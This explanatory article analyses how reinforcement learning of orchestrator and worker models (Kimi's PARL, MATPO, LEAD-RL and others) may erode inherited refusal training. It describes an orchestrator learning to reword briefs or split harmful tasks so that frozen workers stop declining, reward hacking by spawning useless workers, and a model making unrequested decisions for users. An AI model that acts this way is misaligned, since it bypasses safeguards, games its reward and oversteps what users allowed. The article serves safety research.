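# Frozen and co-trained worker models in orchestrated AI systems, and what happens to their safety training

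## Orchestrators, workers and the safety training they start with

Some AI systems use several language models, or several copies of one model, on the same task. One of them, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to the others, called workers, and combines their results. Many papers call the orchestrator a main agent, lead agent or planner, and the workers subagents or executors. Developers often train these systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a good final result. The models start that training with habits learned in earlier stages, such as declining harmful requests. Developers can train every model in the system or only the orchestrator, and that choice may affect whether the models keep declining such requests.

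Suppose a user asks why computer chips ran short in 2021 and whether it could happen again. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the steps such a system follows. The orchestrator reads the question, plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context window (the text a model can take in at one time), because a long job can overflow the window and cut the plan off. It then writes instructions for three workers. One is to find out what went wrong with the car chip supply in 2021, another to describe supply chains today, and the third to list the factories under construction and their opening dates. The workers run at the same time, each in its own context window, and do not communicate with each other. Each one searches the web, reads and evaluates the results, searches again and sends back a report.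 The orchestrator combines the reports and, if they leave a gap, can send out another worker with new instructions. Once the orchestrator has enough information, a separate model adds citations to the findings, and the user gets the answer.

A brief is the written instruction that an orchestrator gives a worker. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Its early orchestrators wrote briefs like "research the semiconductor shortage", and one worker studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's searches on the supply chains of 2025. The brief also matters for safety, because workers in these systems have no contact with the user and accept or decline a job based on the brief.

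An orchestrator calls a worker much as it would call a search engine. In *AOrchestra* (2026), an orchestrator can act in the environment itself, delegate a subtask through a tool call, or finish. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) picks workers from a pool by their abilities, cost and tools, runs independent subtasks in parallel, and then either starts another round or answers. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently as long as they can treat one another as tools that take a prompt and return a response. A worker's refusal therefore reaches the orchestrator as a tool result, and the orchestrator can respond to it as it would to a failed search.

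Teams can be much larger than three workers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers working on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and imposed no other structure. Many jobs don't need a team. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends workers when an overfull context measurably hurts a single agent, when tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. Otherwise, it often advises folding the workers back into the main agent.

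### What "refusal" means before agent training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is first trained to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it knowledge but doesn't make it reliably do what a user asks. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good responses, which makes similar responses more probable. Refusal training uses examples or preference ratings that favour declining to make refusals of harmful requests more probable. Afterwards, if someone asks for help stealing patient records, the model is much more likely to begin with "I can't help with that" than with the first step of a plan. This learned behaviour, called inherited safety training here, is stored in the same weights that every later round of training adjusts, not in a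 separate module.

In a chat, a refusal is text that declines the request, but scoring refusals still requires rules. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply that gives a disclaimer and then complies as compliance, and does not count an empty reply as a refusal.

An agent can also emit a tool call, a structured message that names a function and fills in its arguments, which software then executes. Any harm comes from that action. Gupta and colleagues gave models five tools in each of four fields (finance, healthcare, education and law) and wrote one rule per tool to check the name and arguments of each call. A rule fires if, for example, the call switches on an option to include protected health information, or if a field meant for an approval ticket contains "skip_approval". A run is safe if no rule fires, so a model can pass without writing a refusal if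 it makes no call.

If a worker mostly searches and reads, the arguments of its tool calls may reveal very little. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models a web page's address and a single tool to fetch it. One request asked for a summary of the page, and the other asked the model to use the same page for a harmful task. The call needed to fetch the page is identical in both cases, so they examined whether the model makes the call after reading the request, a decision they call tool admission. This decision may not match the model's written response. A model can write a refusal and still fetch the page, or give a harmful answer from memory without fetching it.

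Part of the reason is that, as Nawal and colleagues point out, instruction tuning and refusal training work mainly on the text of the response, and the decision to call a tool comes before that response. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between recognising that a request is harmful and turning that recognition into a refusal. A model with tools may recognise the harm and still fail to refuse.

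### How reinforcement learning on outcomes works

In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and a score determines which of them become more probable. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts over many steps with tools before it is scored.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple setup with one model and one search tool. The model reads a question and starts writing. When it completes a search query, generation pauses, a retriever adds the best-matching passages to the context, and the model continues. The attempt ends when the model gives an answer, stops, or reaches its limit on turns or tokens. A complete attempt recorded for training is called a rollout.

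Each rollout then gets an outcome reward, a single score based only on the final result. Jayadas and colleagues compute it by comparing the answer with a reference answer. The strict version gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, while a looser one gives partial credit for overlapping words. Under the strict version, a correct guess after poor searches scores higher than a good search that ends in a mistake.

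The chip question has no single reference answer, but another model can grade a report against a rubric. Anthropic evaluated its research system this way, on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. None of these criteria gives credit for declining a harmful request. The rubric was meant to judge research quality, and Anthropic presumably tested safety separately, but a training reward based on similar criteria would also give no credit for refusing.

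A raw score says little by itself, since half marks on a very hard question may be excellent. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares attempts at the same question. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO samples a group of rollouts and uses their average instead. The advantage of a rollout with reward R is

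A = (R − mean) / std

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Take five rollouts, the group size Jayadas and colleagues use, and let two answer correctly and three fail. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. If all five succeed, or all five fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing.

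The update then works token by token. Let ρ be the probability that the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it produced the rollout. Training pushes up the quantity

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

averaged over the tokens. Where A is positive, a larger ρ increases the quantity, so the update makes the token more probable. Where A is negative, the update makes it less probable. The clip stops any one batch of rollouts from moving the model too far: with ε at 0.2, there is nothing to gain from pushing ρ above 1.2 in a good rollout or below 0.8 in a bad one.

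GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same A, whatever it contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) highlights. A pointless third search in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the query that found the answer. Credit assignment, the problem of deciding who or what deserves the credit, is harder still when several models share one result. Retrieved passages are an exception. Jayadas and colleagues leave them out of the calculation because otherwise the model would learn to predict text it did not write.

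If one rollout in the group refuses to search, gives no answer and scores 0 while others search and answer correctly, the refusal has a negative advantage, and the update makes each of its tokens less probable. The formula does not distinguish refusals from mistakes, so training of this kind could weaken refusals without anyone intending it.

The usual restraint is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood at the start, and subtract β times the divergence between the model in training and that copy. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as

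q/p − log(q/p) − 1

where p is the token's probability under the model in training and q its probability under the frozen copy. The estimate is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. A token that has gone from a probability of 0.3 to 0.9 contributes about 0.43.

The strength of the penalty depends on β, which *DeepSeekMath* sets at 0.04 and Jayadas and colleagues set at 0.001. At the lower value, the penalty on the example token is 0.0004, far smaller than an advantage of 1.22. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which each round of training takes the current model as the new reference. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for training tool-using models on mathematics, omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Even a strong penalty compares the two models only on text they produce for the training questions. If those questions contain no harmful requests, the penalty does not directly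 compare the models' answers to such requests.

### Whose tokens receive the update

When the workers are frozen, the training update is computed only over the tokens the orchestrator wrote (its plan, briefs and final answer). It excludes the workers' reports, just as it excludes retrieved passages. Co-training adds the tokens the workers wrote, including their search queries and reports.

In the frozen arrangement, the worker's weights stay fixed while the orchestrator learns. Zhang's (2026) survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls this arrangement the cheapest and the most common in practice, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes a prominent case. The worker is frozen only during the orchestrator's training run and may have had agent training of its own beforehand.

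The safety argument for freezing is that a frozen worker, given the same brief, tools and context, is as likely to refuse after the training run as before it. Co-training doesn't guarantee this, because it uses the reward to train the worker on its own tokens.

But the system's behaviour also depends on which briefs the worker receives, and training changes those. If the request were harmful instead of the one about chips, a worker might decline its part in one rollout, leaving the answer incomplete and the score low. In another, the orchestrator might word the brief more blandly, or divide the work so that no single part looks suspicious, and the answer would score well. The advantage would then favour the second set of briefs, although the worker's weights had not changed. An orchestrator might also pick up these habits on harmless tasks, where a cautious worker sometimes declines a good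 brief and rewording it gets the job done. Leaving the workers fixed may therefore not preserve the system's safety behaviour, because the orchestrator could learn to work around their refusals.

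## Training the orchestrator while the workers stay frozen

In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open model with a mode called Agent Swarm. In its announcement, Moonshot says the orchestrator can direct up to 100 workers and coordinate up to 1,500 tool calls. The company kept the workers frozen while it trained the orchestrator with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL).

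### From a rollout to an update

At each step of a PARL rollout, the orchestrator can use a tool itself or create workers and give them parts of the task. In the evaluations in *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator had web search, a browser, a code interpreter and two tools for delegation. One creates a worker from a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before any particular task. The other sends a brief to a worker.

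In one demonstration, a user gave the system 32 recordings of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, totalling 24 hours, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator created one worker per recording and told each one which file to analyse and where to save the results. It read the results, created nine more workers to extract short clips, and built the page.

During training, the workers run on what Moonshot calls "fixed intermediate policy checkpoints", apparently copies of the model saved partway through its training. Moonshot treats the workers' reports as observations and trains only on the orchestrator's tokens. The orchestrator writes the workers' system prompts and briefs, so PARL can change nearly all the instructions a worker receives while its weights stay fixed.

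The update closely resembles GRPO. The main difference is that Moonshot doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. In a group of five rollouts with two successes scored 1 and three failures scored 0, each success gets an advantage of +0.6 and each failure gets −0.4. The update excludes any token whose probability has moved too far in either direction since the rollout, whatever the sign of its advantage.

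There is also a penalty on movement, and it differs from the KL penalty against a frozen starting copy. For each token, Moonshot penalises

τ (log(p / p_old))²

where p is the token's probability under the model in training, p_old is its probability under the model that produced the rollouts, and τ sets the strength. Each new batch of rollouts comes from a newer model, so p_old moves along with training. The penalty keeps single steps small, but it doesn't pull the orchestrator back towards the model it was at the start. Over many steps the orchestrator can drift a long way, and nothing in the published formula specifically protects its own inherited safety training.

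### The reward and the two failures it addresses

The reward for a rollout has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating workers, and the second rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two terms count. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. Moonshot does not publish the starting values of λ₁ and λ₂ or the exact formulas for the first two terms.

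Moonshot added r_parallel because of a failure it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. This could happen because an orchestrator that hasn't been trained to delegate writes poor briefs, so its early attempts with workers may score worse than its attempts alone. Training then makes delegation rarer, so the orchestrator has fewer chances to improve at it.

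Rewarding the orchestrator for creating workers lets it raise its score by creating ones that serve no useful purpose. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the developers wanted. The r_finish term makes the tactic less effective, because creating many workers with impossible or meaningless jobs adds little to the score if they don't finish.

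Suppose, for illustration, that λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2 and that each term runs from 0 to 1. On a task that no rollout solves, an orchestrator working alone scores 0, one that creates many workers with hopeless jobs scores 0.2, and one that splits the task sensibly and gets every part back scores 0.4. The update therefore favours delegation even before delegation has produced a right answer. Without the extra terms, all these rollouts would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

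The r_finish term isn't a complete defence, because an orchestrator could also hand out trivial jobs. Moonshot limits this problem by gradually lowering both weights to zero during training, after which only the final result counts. Until then, the orchestrator may lose part of r_finish when a worker declines its subtask, although Moonshot doesn't define what counts as completion.

Once the extra payments have gone, the orchestrator needs another reason to delegate. The time limit provides one. Moonshot limits rollouts by critical steps instead of total steps:

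CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

Here t is the stage number in a rollout, S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in that stage (usually one), and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by worker i. Only the slowest worker in each stage adds to the critical-step count. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three workers, which need 20, 30 and 50 steps. The stage has 51 critical steps, although the system takes 101 steps in all. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 25 steps reduces the critical steps to 31. Adding a fifth worker with a ten-step job would leave the count at 31.

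The training tasks also encourage parallel work. Moonshot wrote synthetic tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its budget of steps and tool calls. Some require searching many independent sources, and others require following several lines of reasoning and combining them late in the task. Moonshot also included tasks that involve analyzing long documents or downloading files in large batches. It didn't instruct the orchestrator to work in parallel in any of the prompts. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose steadily during training.

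To save compute, Moonshot first trains the orchestrator with small workers and later switches to larger ones. The workers use much of the compute in a rollout. In the BrowseComp evaluation, for example, the orchestrator may take up to 15 steps, while each worker may take up to 100.

### Moonshot's reasons for freezing

Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the workers, and neither is safety. The first is credit assignment, since a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which workers did their jobs well.

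The second reason is stability. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for users, compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the workers to the players. If all the players changed tactics at once, the team would fall into chaos, so only the coach trains. An orchestrator learns by trial which briefs work, and those lessons may go out of date if the workers keep changing.

These are good engineering reasons, but we can learn little from them about refusals. The benchmarks in *Kimi K2.5* cover reasoning, coding, vision, search and computer use, and none measures whether the orchestrator or its workers decline harmful requests. If freezing preserved the workers' inherited safety training, that was a side effect, and Moonshot did not report measuring it.

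Freezing the workers also solves only part of the credit problem. The orchestrator's plan, briefs and final answer still share one score, and a frozen worker can succeed or fail when given the same brief. A good decision by the orchestrator can therefore be part of a failed rollout.

### How well the swarm performs

Moonshot tested the swarm on three benchmarks. BrowseComp's questions take a lot of browsing to answer. WideSearch requires a system to collect many facts from different sources, and the item F1 score combines the share of required items the system found with the share of its items that were correct. Moonshot built the third itself, from large searches, bulk downloads, sets of more than 100 documents and very long writing tasks.

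| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 alone with context management | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (item F1) | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house benchmark | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

Much of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp comes from how Moonshot ran the single agent. That agent had a context window of 256,000 tokens, and Moonshot counted a task as failed if the window overflowed. When the agent could instead discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, only 3.5 points behind the swarm. Workers also help avoid overflow, since each has its own window and the orchestrator receives only its report.

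Later models have weakened the case further, since a swarm is no longer necessary for a high score on BrowseComp. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of a newer model, reports a score of 90.4 with a window of one million tokens and no context management. Kimi K3 is also much larger than K2.5, so the longer window explains only some of the improvement.

The gain in speed may last longer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's running time grew from about 1.8 times a common baseline to more than 7 times, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. But according to Moonshot AI, a swarm task uses several times as much credit as an ordinary agent task.

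The help page also lists BrowseComp scores of 15.9 for a single agent and 33.3 for the swarm, but doesn't describe the set-up. These scores are far below the technical report's and probably come from a different test or an earlier stage of training. The technical report documents its settings, so its scores deserve more weight.

These evaluations compare a swarm with a single agent. Moonshot doesn't compare a trained orchestrator with an untrained one, or frozen workers with co-trained ones. The scores therefore show that the finished system performs well, but not how much of the gain came from PARL or whether freezing the workers hurt performance.

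### A different way to train only the orchestrator

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also updates only the orchestrator and treats the workers as part of its environment. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, or milestone, and plans how to reach it, choosing workers from a mixed pool. The plan is a graph that assigns each subtask to a worker and shows which subtasks depend on the results of others. The orchestrator reads the results before setting the next milestone.

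Liu and colleagues' main innovation is a better way to judge single decisions. In PARL, every orchestrator token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Their method returns to a milestone or plan partway through a rollout, keeps everything before it, and has the orchestrator make that decision again. The system then runs the rest of the task from each alternative. Because the alternatives share a history, differences in their results are better evidence of the decision's quality.

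A handful of continuations can still mislead, because the workers' results vary. The method therefore turns the number of successes into a probability. If k of n continuations succeed, the performance reward is

R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. R is the estimated chance that this decision has a higher success rate than a hypothetical decision that failed all n times. One success in one attempt gives 0.83. Two in four gives 0.92, since two successes are stronger evidence that the decision can work, even though half the attempts failed. Four in four gives 0.996, and no successes at all gives 0.5.

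A second reward is higher for decisions that cost less than their alternatives. A third is 1 for a well-formed milestone or plan that runs successfully and 0 otherwise. The method computes a separate advantage from each reward, sums the advantages with fixed weights, and applies the usual GRPO update. Unlike PARL, it has no reward simply for creating workers.

On seven benchmarks in mathematics, simulated physical tasks and research, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It also worked with sets of workers that Liu and colleagues introduced only at evaluation. This makes it easier to keep the workers frozen in deployment, because they can be separate models with their own weights. The workers' refusals therefore depend on which models the operator chooses, and the operator can replace a cautious model without further training.

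### What is frozen, and for how long

Kimi's workers come from the same line of models as its orchestrator, so it is harder to say what freezing them protects. Freezing doesn't undo the workers' earlier training or determine which model Moonshot later uses as a worker.

The phrase "intermediate policy checkpoints" suggests that the workers had already been through some reinforcement learning before this run, because a "policy" in reinforcement learning is the model that chooses the actions. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't identify the checkpoints or say how far along they were. K2.5's training as a whole included reinforcement learning on agent tasks, with rule-based rewards for results that software can check. For chat assistants, coding agents and search agents, Moonshot added scores from other models acting as judges. Its examples of what these judges reward include helpfulness, relevance and strict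 instruction following, but not declining harmful requests, although the list may be incomplete.

If earlier training of this kind had already weakened a checkpoint's refusals, freezing the checkpoint would leave them weak. A developer who wanted to use freezing as a safety measure would therefore have to test that checkpoint before training the orchestrator, even if the original chat model refused reliably.

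Frozen workers can be replaced even during the run. Moonshot switches from small workers to larger ones between phases, without training either on the orchestrator's rewards. The new workers may refuse different requests, and the orchestrator carries over behavior it learned with the old ones.

Freezing the workers during training can cause a bigger problem at deployment if the same updated checkpoint then plays both roles. The orchestrator learned to direct an older model, but now it directs a copy of its updated self. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this mismatch as a performance problem and train both roles together partly to avoid it, but it also matters for safety.

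Suppose a developer trains an orchestrator with frozen workers, then discards the old worker checkpoint and uses the new one for both roles, with separate contexts and instructions for each. Although the update didn't train on the workers' tokens, it changed the weights that will now produce them. If training made the orchestrator less likely to decline a request, some of that change might carry over to the worker's role. The Kimi results don't show how much would carry over.

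Training a PARL orchestrator may change the worker's refusals, because the orchestrator can search and browse for itself, and its training may reinforce the same kinds of tool calls that workers make. The change could be small, since the orchestrator trains mostly on tasks that favour delegation and a worker's context looks quite different. But the argument that frozen weights guarantee unchanged behaviour no longer applies, because the deployed worker doesn't have those weights.

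Moonshot's documents suggest that Kimi may work this way. A caption in the technical report describes the workers used in tests as "K2.5-based", which could mean the final model or an earlier checkpoint. The tool that creates a worker takes only a name and a system prompt, with no option to choose a model. Moonshot released a single post-trained K2.5 checkpoint, so an outside developer building a swarm from that release alone would have to use it for both the orchestrator and the workers.

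The sources on later versions leave the question open. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 began running the swarm in April 2026, with up to 300 workers and more than 4,000 tool calls in one task. The help page attributes this version's swarm to PARL too, and says the swarm now runs on Kimi K3. It describes the workers as frozen during training but doesn't identify which weights they use in the product. The Kimi K3 announcement mentions an analysis of gravitational waves with more than 20 workers running at once, but gives no details of how Moonshot trained the swarm.

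Developers have a financial reason to use one checkpoint for everything. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on systems with 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Keeping a second model of that size just to preserve an older worker would be expensive. A smaller frozen worker would cost less, but it would probably do worse work.

If K3 does serve as the workers, they carry the effects of K3's own agent training. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists reinforcement learning among the highlights of the model's later training. According to two outside summaries of the report, *Kimi K3* and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained separate models for general, agent and coding tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, then used these nine models as teachers to train a single student model,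 a process called distillation. The student writes its own responses, and the teacher for that kind of task supplies the training signal.

Reinforcement learning can also affect a worker through distillation. If the teachers for agent tasks had become less likely to refuse, the student could learn that from them, even if nobody trained it as a worker in a swarm. Neither summary reports a drop in refusals, so for K3 this is only a possibility to test.

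Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. When K3 meets a small problem or an ambiguous instruction, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot links this to training on long and difficult tasks, and advises developers to put explicit limits in the system prompt or in a file of instructions for the agent. In K2.5's swarm, the orchestrator writes each worker's system prompt. If K3's swarm works the same way, the limits will reach the workers only if the orchestrator passes them on or the developer adds them separately.

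Old transcripts can also carry the effects of a training run into the next model. Moonshot generated responses for K2.5's instruction tuning with the earlier models K2 and K2 Thinking and with in-house expert models. In its vision training, it also used reinforcement learning rollouts for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them.

A developer could likewise train the next model on successful swarm rollouts, including the workers' parts. If a worker's refusal usually leaves the final answer incomplete, keeping only the successful rollouts will remove many refusals and retain the transcripts in which workers complied. Training on the workers' parts would then teach the next model to comply more often, even though the workers were frozen when those transcripts were made. Moonshot doesn't report using swarm transcripts this way.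 To rule this out, a developer would need to leave the workers' parts out of the training data or check that refusals of harmful subtasks survive the filter.

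## Training the workers on the system's results

In co-training, developers use the score for the system's final answer to update the workers as well as the orchestrator. They have to decide whether the two roles share weights and how to divide credit for a joint result. Both decisions affect how training can change a worker's refusals.

### One model for both roles, or one for each

The simplest option is to train one model as both orchestrator and worker, as Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* with a method called MATPO. The model plans and delegates under one system prompt, and under another it carries out a subtask by searching the web and reading pages. A rollout consists of one orchestrator transcript and a separate transcript for each subtask. MATPO puts all of these transcripts in one batch and updates the model on every token it wrote,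 in either role. Training one model this way takes less memory than training two and works with existing software.

*WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also trained one model, with only 4 billion parameters, as both orchestrator and worker. The orchestrator can't search directly because its only tool sends out workers, up to ten per turn. It waits for all of them to finish before it continues.

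Both systems outperformed a trained single agent. On WideSearch, WideSeek-R1 reached an item F1 score of 40.0, against 31.2 for the untrained model in the same arrangement and 28.1 for a single agent trained on the same data. MATPO scored 42.6% on GAIA-text, a set of questions for general assistants, where a trained single agent scored 32.2%. But neither study included an orchestrator trained with frozen workers for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from training the workers.

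MATPO also provides little evidence about refusals. Mo and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-base, the pretrained version of an open model, before instruction tuning and refusal training, so it had little safety training to lose. However, they repeat the user's original question in the worker's system prompt, which could help the worker refuse by giving it a chance to notice that a harmless-looking brief serves a harmful purpose. They did this to improve performance, and it helped substantially.

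Workers are easier to freeze when they are separate models from the orchestrator. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained an orchestrator and a worker as two models with a method called M-GRPO. Both started as copies of the same 30-billion-parameter model, but each had its own group of computers. The orchestrator's group wrote its scores to a shared database, and the worker's group read them and computed its own update.

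Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, compared training a separate model for each agent with training one model shared by both. On coding tasks, where one agent writes a program and the other writes tests for it, separate 1.7-billion-parameter models scored about 3 points higher on average than a shared one. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the shared model scored higher (39.6% against 35.2%), perhaps because the two agents do similar work there and can learn from each other's attempts. The agents work in fixed pairs and neither can delegate freely, so the results may not carry over to an orchestrator with a swarm of workers.

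### Dividing the credit

MATPO and WideSeek-R1 use the simplest rule. They compute one advantage per rollout from the final answer and give it to every agent that took part.

Xu and colleagues chose this rule because they worry that a more complex scheme would invite reward hacking. They acknowledge that under this rule the training signal can't distinguish a bad plan from a bad search. They also average the update over the agents in a rollout, so each agent in a team of one orchestrator and nine workers counts for a tenth. Otherwise rollouts with many workers would dominate training, and the orchestrator might learn to keep launching workers without improving the answer.

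M-GRPO gives each worker its own score. A worker receives 0.1 for a valid format, up to 0.4 if the orchestrator's final answer is correct, and up to 0.5 for the quality of its own work, as judged by another language model. Output in an invalid format scores 0, whatever its content. The method then compares each worker's score with those of the other workers on the same question. Because some rollouts use more workers than others, it randomly copies or drops worker transcripts until each rollout has eight.

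According to Hong and colleagues, the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 is crucial. If the final answer counts for too much, good workers lose credit when the orchestrator makes a mistake. If the judge's score counts for too much, workers learn to raise that score in ways that don't help the team.

Zhao and colleagues also add a local score to the team's score. In the coding pair, the team's score is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The agent that writes tests also earns a local score based on how often a known correct program passes its tests.

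These local scores reward an agent for doing its assigned job well. None of them rewards it for recognising that it should decline the job, so moving from team credit to individual credit doesn't by itself protect refusals.

### Why simple joint training can be unstable

When several agents take turns, GRPO's comparison between attempts can be misleading. The rollouts for a question all start from the same prompt, but by the second turn each agent is responding to what its teammates wrote, which differs between rollouts. An agent may then get a high advantage because its teammate left it an easy problem.

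When Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to a pair of coding agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the pair's score on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, fell from 17.6% to 10.3%. They instead had each agent write four replies to the same prompt at each turn, compared only those four, and continued with the best one. With this method, the pair scored 18.1%.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, identified another cause. GRPO measures every agent against the same group average, but some agents may be active mainly in the rollouts that go badly. They show that the average squared size of an agent's update scales mainly with

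(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the whole group, and μₖ and σₖ are the same quantities computed only over the steps in which agent k was active.

Suppose four of five rollouts succeed. The group mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and the failure has −2. Suppose also that the system calls its search agent only when a rollout is going badly, which happens once in one of the successes and three times in the failure. The search agent's four outputs get +0.5, −2, −2 and −2. The formula gives about 3.1, so the search agent's average squared update is roughly three times the normal size, and most of it makes what the agent wrote less likely.

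Feng and colleagues instead measure each agent against its own average. In the example, the search agent's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43. Its output in the successful rollout now gets an advantage of +1.73, and its other three outputs get −0.58 each. These sum to zero, and the formula gives exactly 1.

They tested this on a team with a verifier that decides whether there is enough evidence, a search agent that looks for more, and an answer agent that writes the reply. With separate 7-billion-parameter models and ordinary GRPO, the team learned to stop calling the search agent. It averaged 28.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, far below the 42.1% of a trained single agent. With the correction, it reached 43.8%. The problem was less severe in two other setups. The correction added 2.4 points with separate 3-billion-parameter models, and only 1 point when the three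 agents shared one 7-billion-parameter model.

The correction does little to preserve refusals, because it changes the size of an agent's advantages but usually not their sign. If rewards are 0 or 1, an output from a failed rollout cannot get a positive advantage. When a worker refuses in a failed rollout, training therefore still discourages the refusal, unless all the worker's outputs for that question came from failed rollouts, which makes their advantages zero.

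### LEAD-RL and its gate

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues published LEAD-RL, a method that tries to give each worker credit for the quality of its own report. One model serves as both the orchestrator and the workers, and training updates it in both roles. The only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The orchestrator gets the usual team advantage, but each worker's advantage first passes through a filter that Wu and colleagues call a gate.

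A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, acts as judge and labels each worker's report. It sees the user's question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and the results the worker's tools returned. It doesn't see the orchestrator's final answer or learn whether the team succeeded. The labels are:

- **Helpful:** the report supplies accurate, well-supported information that advances the research. Ruling out a plausible wrong answer counts.
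- **Harmful:** the report confidently makes a seriously misleading claim, for example by endorsing a wrong answer or inventing evidence.
- **Neutral:** everything else, including cautious searches that found nothing and correct guesses without support.

If the judge's stated confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the label becomes neutral. The gate then adjusts the team advantage A as follows:

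g = max(A, 0) for a helpful report

g = A for a neutral report

g = min(A, 0) for a harmful report

A helpful report keeps only a positive advantage, so a good worker isn't penalised when the orchestrator misuses its findings. A harmful report keeps only a negative advantage, so a misleading worker gets no credit when the team succeeds anyway. A neutral report keeps its advantage, whether positive or negative.

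LEAD-RL also makes the workers' updates smaller than the orchestrator's. It multiplies the gated advantage by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training, then divides the result by the number of workers in the rollout whose gated advantage isn't zero. A KL term penalizes both roles for diverging from the same reference model, but its coefficient is only 0.001, as in the small search agents described earlier.

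Here, "harmful" means only that the research is misleading. The judge doesn't assess whether the subtask was dangerous, so an accurate, well-sourced report that helped someone commit a crime could count as helpful. Wu and colleagues didn't measure refusals or other safety behaviour.

The LEAD-RL paper compares its method with two other kinds of reinforcement learning. All three start from the same model and use the same training data. In one alternative, the workers stay fixed and only the orchestrator learns. In the other, both roles learn and every worker gets the unfiltered team advantage. The table shows the results on BrowseComp. When workers run in parallel, only the slowest one adds to the count of critical steps, much as in Kimi's swarm.

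| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Misleading reports (%) | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50 | 27.11 | 12.89 | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39 | 27.42 | 11.21 | 422 |
| Joint, shared credit | 71.00 | 21.15 | 13.84 | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49 | 31.52 | 9.87 | 244 |

Joint training with shared credit made fewer of the workers' reports helpful and more of them misleading, as we would expect if workers were getting credit for their teammates' successes. LEAD-RL improved both figures.

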